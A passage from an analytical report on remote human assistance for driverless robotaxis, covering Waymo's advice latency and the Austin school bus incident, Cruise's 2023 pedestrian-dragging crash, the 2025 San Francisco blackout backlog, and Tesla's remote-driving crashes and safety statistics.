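| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
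| Aurora | Not given | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Not given |

The figures aren't fully comparable because some are medians and others are ranges or worst cases, and because Motional's cars usually still have a person aboard. The slowest messages matter most for safety, but a median doesn't show how slow they are. May Mobility's worst case is about four times its usual figure. Waymo gave only medians, although Markey had also asked for the worst case.

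Waymo and Markey's office also disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo says that the route through the network matters much more than the miles, and that its two US sites have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Markey's office points out that latency on Waymo's overseas link is still two-thirds higher than on its domestic one. Both points are true, but they don't show whether an extra tenth of a second is dangerous.

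### When a delay matters

The companies respond that latency matters much less for advice than for remote driving, because the car remains in control. Zoox, which explained this most fully, said that its staff don't have to respond in time to prevent a collision, and that even if their picture of the street is out of date, the car would not follow guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

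Some rough numbers support them. Suppose an exchange takes five seconds in total. Using an agent in the Philippines instead of Michigan adds about 0.2 seconds to the round trip. A pedestrian walking at an ordinary pace covers less than 30 centimetres in 0.2 seconds, but about seven metres in five seconds, enough to cross two lanes. The street can change much more while the agent is looking and thinking than while the data travels, so a car that follows advice has to check the street again before it moves, however fast its connection. If it does this reliably, the difference between 150 and 250 milliseconds is minor.

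A long delay is more serious if the car needs the answer while moving, or if the agent has to keep watching the car after directing it through an area it would normally avoid. Waymo tells its agents to escalate when latency becomes significant.

The larger weakness in the companies' answer is that it assumes the car can check the advice it receives. The car can check whether a suggested path is clear, because its own sensors would detect a cyclist there. But sometimes a car requests help because it cannot interpret what its sensors detect, and then it has little basis for rejecting wrong advice, even if the advice arrives instantly.

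### The school bus in Austin

That happened in Austin, Texas, shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped on a street with two lanes in each direction and no central divider. Its red lights were flashing, both stop arms were out, and students were boarding. Texas law required traffic in both directions to stop.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video to reconstruct how a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus. The car, which was empty, approached from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth driver passed the bus. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while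 its stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them driven by people, and nobody was hurt.

Shepardson reported that other cars passing the bus prompted the question. This is plausible, since passing traffic suggests that a bus isn't loading children, but the NTSB gives no reason for the question.

Markey's office asked whether a slow connection or an agent without a US licence might explain the wrong answer. Neither seems likely, because the agent was in Michigan, on the faster of Waymo's links. The stop arms were also still out when the car set off, so an extra second of latency would not have changed the correct answer. The NTSB has not explained why the agent got it wrong. Possible reasons include an unclear image, a hasty look and confusion about what counts as an active signal. Waymo assesses its agents partly on how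 quickly they handle requests, which could encourage haste, though there is no evidence that it did here.

The car was stopped, so it was safe while it waited and the agent had time to look properly. The arrangement still failed because the agent gave the wrong answer and the car accepted it. Markey's office concluded that the event casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their cars ignore dangerous advice. I would conclude more narrowly that these assurances may well hold when an agent suggests a path that leads into a cyclist, but fail when the agent supplies the fact on which the car's decision depends.

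Under a safer rule, a car whose agent answers "no" would stay put until a second agent agrees that the signals are off, or until the bus moves. A wrong "no" sends the car past children who may be crossing, whereas a wrong "yes" only keeps it behind the bus for perhaps a minute longer than necessary. The rule would cause some delay and annoy the drivers behind, but this seems a small drawback for a situation this uncommon.

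The NTSB had not determined the cause of the event when the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). The NTSB's account was still preliminary in September 2026, and no later findings have appeared. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.

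### Violations before and after the fix

The Austin event was one of a series, and most of the earlier ones had a different cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, traces them to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. Because of the change, some cars stopped for a school bus and then drove on when their software wrongly identified them as blocking it.

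Waymo finished installing a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles on 17 November 2025. The updated software no longer gives priority to clearing the way when a school bus has its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The fix works only if the software identifies those signals as active, and on 12 January an agent incorrectly told a car that they were not.

By the middle of that month, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations since the start of the school year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The district had asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked the company whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request. It could instead have put safety drivers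 back in its Austin cars during those hours, as Koopman suggested. In staged autonomy, a company should be willing to return to an earlier stage when evidence shows its cars are not ready, and bringing back safety drivers for those hours would have been a small change.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after Waymo completed the fix. This count alone does not show that the fix failed, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the fix, and the period afterwards was much longer. NHTSA would need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus to tell whether the fix worked. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA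 ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March. But a violation leads to a citation only if someone detects it, and Koopman notes that most reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras.

Sources disagree about whether Waymo's cars are worse than human drivers around school buses. Mauricio Peña, the company's chief safety officer, said they are better, in Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). Koopman roughly estimates that they commit violations at perhaps ten times the rate of human drivers. Human drivers commit the vast majority of the thousands of violations in Austin, but they also do nearly all the driving there, so the totals don't show which is worse.

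### The crash record

Waymo has much stronger evidence about crashes. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. In its February letter, Waymo had cited 90% fewer crashes with serious or worse injuries over its first 127 million miles. The newer figure covers injuries of any severity, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the cars got worse.

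The comparison needs a crash rate for Waymo's cars and one for human drivers. For its own cars, Waymo uses the crash reports it must file with NHTSA and counts any crash with a reported injury, whoever was at fault. There is no equally complete record for human drivers, so Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, who published the method in 2025 with results for 56.7 million miles, built a benchmark from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same areas. They adjusted it for the streets where Waymo's cars drive, since a busy city centre has more crashes per mile than a quiet suburb. They also adjusted for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates make up about 32% of injury crashes.

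Suppose the benchmark is four injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers would then have had about 1,080 such crashes in 270 million miles, and Waymo's cars about 194. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The correction for unreported crashes favors Waymo because it raises the human crash rate by almost half. Without the correction, an 82% reduction would be about 74%.

Another objection is that the human benchmark includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers, and many old cars without automatic emergency braking. A sober, attentive driver in a new car would do better, so Waymo's advantage over such a driver is likely smaller than 82%. For the advantage to vanish, impairment, inattention and old equipment would have to account for more than four-fifths of all injury crashes. They probably account for a large share, but it would be surprising if they accounted for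 that much.

Waymo also did the analysis itself. Outsiders can check part of it because Waymo, unlike some competitors, doesn't ask NHTSA to keep its crash descriptions confidential. The human benchmark involves more judgement and is harder to verify.

Koopman's objection about software is the most important for judging future safety. He argued that if the school bus failures were new in autumn 2025, they would undermine safety claims based on past miles, because different software drove those miles. Waymo confirmed in its recall report that the behaviour first appeared with the August release. A recent problem can also have little effect on a total built up over years. At four million miles a week, a release in use for two months would cover about 35 million miles. If it doubled the rate of injury crashes, the overall reduction would fall only from 82% to about 80%. Separate results for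 each major release would be much more informative.

The record is also still too short to show much about deaths, because human drivers would cause only about three in 270 million miles at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. It leaves out dangerous behaviour that injures no one, such as when the car passed the bus in Austin, or when cars entered a construction closure before California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

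### Car and staff together

The 82% figure for these driverless miles reflects the combined effect of the software, the agents, the response team, and Waymo's choice of where and when to operate. Results from the test miles with safety drivers also reflected both the machine and the people supporting it.

Nobody outside Waymo can separate these contributions. Markey asked each company for every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Motional said it had none, and Waymo declined to answer, again citing confidentiality. Waymo could publish its crash rate for the minute or so after a car acts on advice, alongside the rate for the rest of its driving. This would show whether crashes are more common after advice, though not whether the advice caused them, because cars request help in difficult places.

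The combined figure is the right one for a passenger deciding whether to get in, since the passenger gets the car and the staff together. It is much less useful for deciding how many staff Waymo can do without. Claims Journal has pointed to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000 vehicles, which would need around 465 people on duty at February's ratio of about 43 vehicles per person. Waymo expects its cars to need less help as they improve, so it may operate safely with fewer people, but the present crash record can't show how many fewer.

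## When a stopped car is not safe: Cruise in 2023 and the San Francisco blackout of 2025

A remote adviser can take time to answer only if the car is safe while it waits. This condition failed twice in San Francisco, in opposite ways. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. In December 2025 a power cut knocked out the city's traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped at junctions and stayed there because staff could not answer their requests fast enough.

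### Two collisions in three seconds

Cruise's cars had no safety driver, and nobody monitored them continuously from afar. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) explains that contractors at a centre in Arizona responded when a car requested help, and that the car's software determined whether to wait for them.

The fullest account of the crash is a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise hired both firms and blacked out parts of the technical analysis.

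At 9:29 pm on 2 October, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver stood side by side at a red light. When the light turned green, both headed for a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman had begun to cross against the pedestrian signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car, then paused in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her. The Nissan's driver hit her at about 22 mph without braking, throwing her into the Cruise car's lane, and then fled.

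Cruise's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for them were consistent with a collision, but it did not account for that possibility. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it hit her, when it was about 6.5 metres from the point of contact. Exponent calculated that a brake command at that moment would just have prevented contact. The software sent one about half a second later, and the car struck her at 18.6 mph.

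Exponent thought a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, since people need more than a second to react. Koopman points out that the car had accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Both may be right, because a human who had also sped up could not have avoided her, but slowing down would have left more time to stop.

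### Why the car moved again

The car came to a stop 1.78 seconds after it hit her. It set off again 0.05 seconds later.

Cruise had programmed its cars to stay where they were after some collisions and to pull over out of traffic after others, including certain side impacts. The software located an impact by checking where it had last tracked the other party. The woman was so close to the car that the relevant lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, and the software wrongly placed her beside the car instead of in front of it. It therefore classified the collision as one of these side impacts and directed the car to pull over.

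A second error made this worse. The car was already in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that it still had to find a place to stop.

The car dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. Her body obstructed the wheels, and the software stopped the car in response to their abnormal rotation, 8.8 seconds after the first contact. A rear wheel came to rest on her legs. The software never detected that someone was trapped, although her feet and lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. If the wheels had turned normally, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries.

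The pull-over was meant to bring the car to a minimal risk condition. Brettin and colleagues argue that a manoeuvre can be described that way only if the vehicle first assesses its surroundings and the risk. Cruise's software made a wrong assessment and acted on it before anyone could check it. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

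Koopman suggests that Cruise may have chosen to pull over so quickly because San Francisco had complained for months about its cars blocking lanes. The published report gives no reason, so this is a guess, but it is plausible because a company under pressure to clear the road will be tempted to make its cars move sooner after a stop.

### What the remote staff could do

Within seconds of the impact, the car sent Arizona a three-second video that showed the collision but not the dragging. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combined the report's separate timelines and found that remote staff connected to the car's live video and sound within five seconds. The car was already moving by then. Quinn Emanuel was unable to interview the operators, but notes from Cruise's own interviews record that one saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV" and another saw the car "already pulling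 over to the side".

A remote operator would have had to understand the scene and stop the car in about four seconds to shorten the dragging. The operator's job was to answer requests for guidance, and someone who has just opened a video feed can't be relied on to react that quickly.

Remote staff are very unlikely to have caused the Cruise car to pull over, because it began to do so 1.83 seconds after impact. Cruise later told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that the car had decided to move on its own and that remote staff gave input only after its final stop. However, a Cruise employee had proposed an explanation that seems to blame the remote staff. In notes written the day before a meeting with the federal regulator NHTSA, the employee suggested saying that remote assistance had classified the crash as a "minor collision", which made pulling over a permissible response.

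The remote staff were more useful after that. They spoke through the car to emergency crews, who asked them to keep it still while the crews freed the woman. But Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services, whereas Waymo's agent did so after the Santa Monica crash. A bystander called them about two minutes after the impact. Cruise also waited more than a week to interview its remote operators about what they had seen.

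Koopman recommends that a car that has hit a pedestrian wait for remote confirmation before it moves. This seems right, and the rule could be broader, with the car staying put after any collision with something other than a vehicle until a person has looked. Cruise's software could have followed such a rule without recognising that a woman was trapped, because it had already detected that the car had hit something. The rule would need exceptions, for example on a railway crossing. It would also sometimes block a lane for a minute or two over a rubbish bin, but avoiding another dragging is worth that delay.

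### How often Cruise's cars needed help

The crash drew attention to how much Cruise relied on people. According to Teslarati, the New York Times reported that staff intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, replied that this figure counted how often cars opened a remote session, and that the cars resolved many of these before a human looked. He said cars received remote assistance 2% to 4% of the time. Gizmodo (2023) reported that, according to a spokesperson, sessions typically occurred every four to five miles.

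Cruise had one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, according to The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*. If 20 cars each need help 2% to 4% of the time, one assistant is busy for 40% to 80% of a shift, so the company's figures are consistent with each other. Vogt also said that reducing the need for help much further would bring little financial benefit. That makes sense at Cruise's ratio, but less so for a company that wants one person to cover far more cars.

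### The end of Cruise

Cruise's handling of the crash hurt the company at least as much as the crash itself. By the next morning, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging, but Cruise showed journalists a video that ended before the dragging began and told them that the car had stopped immediately after impact. In meetings with officials, its staff planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel concluded that they probably did play it, but that a poor internet connection may have kept officials from seeing the dragging, and that nobody from Cruise pointed it out. The DMV maintains that Cruise did not show it that footage.

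The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise paused its driverless cars everywhere two days later. Vogt and many other leaders left, and the company cut 24% of its workforce. Koopman notes that the woman reportedly received a settlement of $8 million to $12 million. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because two crash reports had left out the dragging. The U.S. Attorney's Office announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company had also agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record. Cruise had ceased operations by January 2025, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), which closed the agency's investigation.

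Koopman thinks the DMV was reacting more to feeling misled by Cruise than to the crash, so these events do not show that regulators shut Cruise down because remote assistance had failed.

The safety problem itself had a fairly simple fix. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered the software on 950 vehicles and described an update that would have kept the car stationary on 2 October. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise had driven only about five million miles in total, but a fleet that drives four million miles a week, roughly Waymo's pace, could have such a collision once every two and a half weeks to six months.

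### Dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also says the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion in some places.

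*Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. One resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the intersection outside his home and that his Uber driver had to swerve between them to pick him up.

Waymo says that it paused the service as officials urged residents to stay at home, then told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. Its account leaves out a request from Mayor Daniel Lurie, who said he had phoned a Waymo chief executive on Saturday and asked for the cars' immediate removal after hearing that they were worsening traffic and obstructing emergency vehicles. The two accounts are compatible, and the San Francisco Standard (2025), which reported the call, suggested that Waymo may have acted because of it. Service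 was back by 6 pm on Sunday, according to ABC7 News' *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections* (2025).

The figure of 7,000 crossings is less reassuring than it looks because Waymo did not publish how many requests the cars made, how long the delays lasted or how many cars got stuck. If even 2% of cars at dark signals had waited several minutes for an answer, they would have blocked well over a hundred lanes in a city already in gridlock.

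### When every car asks at once

A simple calculation shows how quickly this can happen. Waymo's February 2026 figures were about 70 remote staff on duty for about 3,000 cars. Waymo gives no exact time per request, so this calculation assumes 30 seconds.

One person can then answer 120 requests an hour, and 70 people can answer 8,400, or 2.8 per hour for each of 3,000 cars. If the cars average more requests than that, the queue keeps growing.

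The assumption of 30 seconds is at least reasonable. Cruise's cars had a session every 4.5 miles. If they averaged 12 mph, which is also an assumption, that was one session about every 22 minutes, and 2% to 4% of that time is 27 to 54 seconds. This rate is about 2.7 sessions per car per hour, almost the same as the limit of 2.8 for Waymo's staff. Waymo has more than twice as many cars per person as Cruise had, so its cars presumably need less staff time. The limit is still optimistic, because the 70 people include the emergency response team and not everyone is certified for every task.

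On an ordinary day, a shared pool of this size works well. At 2.5 requests per car per hour, the staff would be busy 89% of the time. Yet if requests arrived independently, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of only about one second, because with 70 people working, someone finishes a task about every half second.

A power cut makes requests arrive together. Suppose each of the 3,000 cars requests help exactly once in an hour. The staff are then busy for only 36% of that hour, and if the requests are spread out, hardly any car waits. If all the requests arrive at the same moment, the last car gets its answer after 21 minutes. The average load is the same in both cases, so a low average does not prevent long waits during a surge.

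The blackout affected only one city, but each car there could meet one dark traffic light after another. As an invented example, suppose 600 cars each take two minutes to drive from one dark light to the next and request confirmation at every one. If the staff can give 140 answers a minute, each car gets one about every 4.3 minutes, so it waits about 2.3 minutes at each junction. If the confusion doubles the time per answer from 30 seconds to a minute, the wait grows to more than six and a half minutes. The stopped cars also hold up the traffic around them, which can make the scene harder for the staff to judge.

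During a blackout, it makes more sense for Waymo to answer the cars' requests once for the whole district than to hire more people, since the requests are all about the same power cut. To answer 600 simultaneous requests individually without a queue, Waymo would need 600 people, most of whom would have nothing to do on a normal day.

In response, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that Waymo was rolling out the update across its fleet. The company also promised to revise its emergency procedures, coordinate more closely with the city and update its training for emergency crews. Lurie had asked for a direct line of communication during such events.

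According to Waymo, the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious, and they had worked in smaller outages. A check designed for a small fleet stayed in place until the fleet was too large for it, whereas the usual worry with staged autonomy is that a company will remove human checks too early. Removing this check may also reduce safety if staff sometimes stopped a car from making a mistake. Waymo has not said how often they did, so outsiders can't tell how much the new software reduces safety, if at all.

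Koopman, quoted in a LexisNexis news report on the blackout, said regulators should demand proof that robotaxis would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights, so cars would need more help when it was harder to reach anyone. A test should therefore include a surge of requests for help from a whole city, with part of the network switched off.

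### What happens when stopping fails

*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) uses 11 incidents from news reports, public hearings and official documents to show that stopping is often an inadequate fallback. In one, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in San Francisco's North Beach. In another, a food delivery robot got in the way of a fire engine.

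The researchers call their sample small. They chose incidents in which something had gone wrong, so the list can't show how often a stop causes harm or how often it prevents a crash. In at least three cases, the car moved when it should have stayed still, including one in which it drove away from police during a traffic stop. The researchers attribute the additional harm in what appears to be the Cruise crash to a sudden stop, but the car dragged the woman when it moved after stopping. The collection is still useful because it shows the work that falls to other people.

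After a shooting in Austin that killed three people and sent 14 to hospital, a Waymo car stopped in the road and obstructed an ambulance crew until first responders steered it out of the way by hand. Austin police also had to move Waymo cars that had pulled over in severe weather and partly blocked traffic. In other cases, officers had to contact the company's remote staff to get a car to move. Emergency crews make decisions in seconds, so even a short call to a remote centre can be too slow. Police officers who move robotaxis are doing the job of a field crew, but companies' supervision ratios do not include their work.

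Tandon and colleagues propose several remedies:

- **Recognising gestures.** One experimental system identified traffic controllers' signals correctly almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. Its tests used a limited set of gestures under controlled conditions, without the smoke or bad weather of a real emergency. Some commercial robotaxis already respond to police gestures.
- **Understanding speech.** An officer could tell the car to pull over at the kerb. The software would have to check that the instruction is safe and that the speaker has the authority to give it.
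- **Sharing data.** Cities can publish roadworks and lane closures in a form that cars can read. Coverage is still patchy.
- **More remote help.** Remote staff could give clearer guidance or, where the connection allows, drive the car out of the way themselves.

Gesture recognition would have been useful in the blackout, because police were directing traffic by hand at some junctions. Shared data seems the most promising remedy for city-wide events, since a single message can reach every car. Using remote help more often would suit a single car stuck in front of a fire station, but in the blackout it would have added to the queue. Remote driving takes up even more of an operator's time, because a person steering one car cannot attend to another until the first is clear of the road.

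## Tesla's robotaxis: removing the safety monitor and driving by remote control

Tesla allows remote driving, which might have moved some of the robotaxis that blocked junctions in San Francisco. When a Tesla robotaxi gets stuck, an employee in another building may drive it out. By the end of September 2026, five of these rescues had ended in a crash. Tesla had meanwhile stopped putting safety monitors in its Austin cars, so its record can also be used to roughly compare the same service with and without an employee aboard.

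### From a monitor in every car to none

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* reports that the first riders were invited. The monitors had a kill switch to override the system, TechSpot reported. They had to watch a car that rarely needed intervention, the same job Uber's safety driver had failed to do in Tempe.

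On an October 2025 call, Tesla told investors that its robotaxis had driven 1.25 million miles in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area (*Full transcript*, 2025). Electrek reported that more than a million of those miles came from the Bay Area, where regulations required someone in the driver's seat. That leaves fewer than 250,000 miles for Austin, where Tesla was about to remove its safety monitors.

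Tesla began removing the safety monitors from its robotaxis on 22 January 2026. The public evidence at that point was mostly mileage totals and federal crash reports in which Tesla had blacked out every description of what happened. Neither shows how often monitors had prevented crashes, which is what outsiders most needed to know before Tesla removed them.

Tesla removed its safety monitors slowly. In mid-March it still had only one car running without a monitor, according to Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash* (2026). In April it opened in Dallas and Houston with nobody supervising from inside the car, according to OECD's *Tesla Launches Unsupervised Robotaxi Service in Dallas and Houston* (2026). Tesla released the missing crash descriptions only in May, after those launches. Tracking data from June showed about 16 active cars in Austin, seven in Dallas and three in Houston,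 and some of the Austin cars still had monitors.

Tesla's rollout sped up over the summer. The company opened in Miami in early July. On 22 July its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". This was the main safety evidence Tesla offered before expanding further. By 20 August all of the Austin cars appeared to be running without monitors, according to Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. On 3 September Tesla began giving rides in Austin in the Cybercab, a two-seater designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Tesla's total driverless mileage grew about eightfold in the third quarter, to almost 2 million miles, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*.

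From January to June, Tesla tested one main change on a few cars, which is how staged autonomy should work. Then, in about ten weeks between July and September, it changed the city, the vehicle, the supervision and the size of the fleet, so a new problem would be hard to trace to any one change. The Cybercab also makes it harder to return to in-car supervision, because an employee riding in one could not steer.

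### The rules for remote driving

Tesla described its remote driving rules in a letter to Senator Markey on 26 March 2026, which his office published with Aurora's. Remote staff work in Austin and Palo Alto, California, and connect to a car only when it or its rider asks for help and Tesla's software assigns them the request. They have several options before they drive:

1. They can advise the car or change its path or destination.
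2. They can send a single command, such as a short nudge forwards or backwards, or a system reboot.
3. If everything else has failed, they can take direct control.

Remote operators can take control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can drive it at no more than 10 mph. Elsewhere the letter says that remote driving has to begin from a standstill, which is slightly stricter. Before accepting commands, the car checks the connection quality and the health of its own systems. Tesla says remote driving is meant to get a car out of an awkward position without waiting for emergency crews or the company's field staff.

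Starting remote driving only from a standstill is a sensible rule because it avoids the worst kind of handover, in which a remote person suddenly becomes responsible for a moving car. It also fits the definition of Level 4, since the car stops itself before the remote driver takes over.

The letter did not answer Markey's question about past crashes involving remote staff. By then, two of Tesla's cars had crashed while remote drivers were controlling them, but this was not public.

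### A fence, a barricade and a tree stump

In May, Tesla released descriptions of its Robotaxi crashes, including the first two that happened while a remote driver was controlling the car. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* and Alvarez's *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (2026) reproduce these descriptions.

- **Austin, July 2025.** A car had stopped on the right side of a street and would not go on, so its monitor asked for support. The remote driver turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. The report lists a minor injury.
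- **Austin, January 2026.** A monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver took over after the car had stopped, drove straight ahead and hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph, scraping a wing and a tyre.
- **Houston, May 2026.** A car had stopped on a dead-end residential road. The remote driver took it onto a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. Nobody was hurt.

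Two more crashes followed by the end of September. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counts all five crashes in the federal data. Tesla reported that in four of them the car had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took control.

Federal reports can leave out a remote driver's role in a crash. Tesla reported all five crashes with its automated system "verified engaged", and in two it did not mark a remote operator in the field for the driver. When the January report first appeared, Electrek could report only that a car had hit a fixed object at 9 mph with the automated system on. The description released later showed that a person had been driving. The federal order covers crashes up to 30 seconds after the system is switched off, while Tesla's safety reports for its customers' cars use a limit of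 five seconds, as the Office of Senator Markey has pointed out. Under a five-second limit, a crash ten seconds after a remote driver took over would not count against the software.

The speed limit kept the damage small. A car at 9 mph has about 5% of the energy it would have at 40 mph, and it can stop quickly. If a remote driver needs one second to react and the signals take another 0.3 seconds, the car travels about five metres before it brakes and a little over one metre while braking. It can therefore stop before hitting a barricade seven metres away, but only if the driver has recognised the barricade and knows that the car is heading for it.

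Driving slowly does not solve that problem. A remote driver has a few camera views of a street they have just started looking at, and can't feel the kerb or the slope under the wheels. They also take over in the hardest places, because those are where the software has failed. The Houston stump was hidden, so even someone in the car might have hit it. The collisions with the fence and the barricade look more like mistakes in judging where the car was going, although the reports don't explain them.

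In both Austin crashes, a monitor was in the car and did not prevent the collision. At 8 mph, a car crosses a two-lane street in about two seconds, which leaves little time to intervene. The monitor had just asked a remote operator to take over and may reasonably have assumed that the operator knew what they were doing. A monitor is a weak safeguard if nobody has settled when the monitor should overrule the remote operator.

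A better safeguard would be to let the automated system brake for obstacles while a remote person steers, which might have stopped the car before the barricade. In its letter, Tesla gives speed, acceleration, connection quality and vehicle health as examples of its checks, but does not mention obstacles. Automatic braking wouldn't always work, since a car may be stuck because its system has misidentified something harmless as an obstacle. In that case, the remote driver could confirm an override and continue at walking pace.

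Electrek observed that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, but crash reports leave out the interventions that went well. Five crashes would be alarming in 100 interventions but not in 10,000, and Tesla has not published the total.

Remote drivers were at the controls in five of the 43 crashes that Motorhead counts, or 12%. Even if they had driven 1% of all the miles, which would be a lot for a last resort, they would have crashed about 13 times as often per mile as the cars did the rest of the time. This doesn't prove that they are worse than the software would have been, because they drive in difficult places, but it does show that remote rescue is a risky part of a trip and needs its own safety evidence. More than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox since 2021 include no crash under a remote driver, according to Motorhead, but Waymo's remote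 staff do not drive its cars.

### What 380,000 miles can show

Compton (2026) reported the July claim in *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*. If the claim is right and "notable" has a clear meaning, the question is how bad the cars could be and still produce such a record by luck.

The 3/*n* bound for deaths in test miles applies to any kind of incident. If incidents happen independently at a rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *rn* equals the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. For 380,000 miles with no incidents, the bound is one incident per 127,000 miles, so a higher rate is unlikely but any lower rate is still possible.

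Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, cites Tesla's safety report, according to which the average US driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles. Drivers with that rate would average about 1.7 collisions in 380,000 miles and would have none about 19% of the time. Tesla would have needed about 687,000 miles without a collision to show with 95% confidence that its cars did at least as well as the average driver.

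Its cars had already had collisions. Motorhead counts three driverless crashes in each of May and June. They include the collision with the stump in Houston and one in Dallas, where a car drove into a thin metal chain across a car park entrance at 5 mph. A Tesla with a monitor had hit a similar chain in Austin eight months earlier. A 2 mph bump can fairly be called unremarkable, but a company has to define "notable" before it counts crashes, because otherwise it can leave out any that have happened.

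A stricter definition of "notable" would make the claim easier to believe but less informative. If it meant fatal, for example, almost any fleet would have a clean record over so short a distance.

### Crashes with and without monitors

Motorhead counts 19 crashes with monitors and 24 without through September 2026. The figures are consistent with the federal reports that Electrek and Alvarez reproduce. All 17 crashes up to March had a monitor aboard, and Motorhead's monthly counts from May onwards add up to 24. Later filings may still change the counts for the most recent months. In August 2025 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an audit of whether Tesla was filing its crash reports on time (*Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements*, 2025).

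More crashes without monitors sounds bad until one divides by the miles.

| | With monitors | Without monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Period | June 2025 to mid-January 2026 | January to September 2026 |
| Crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 (estimate) | Nearly 2 million |
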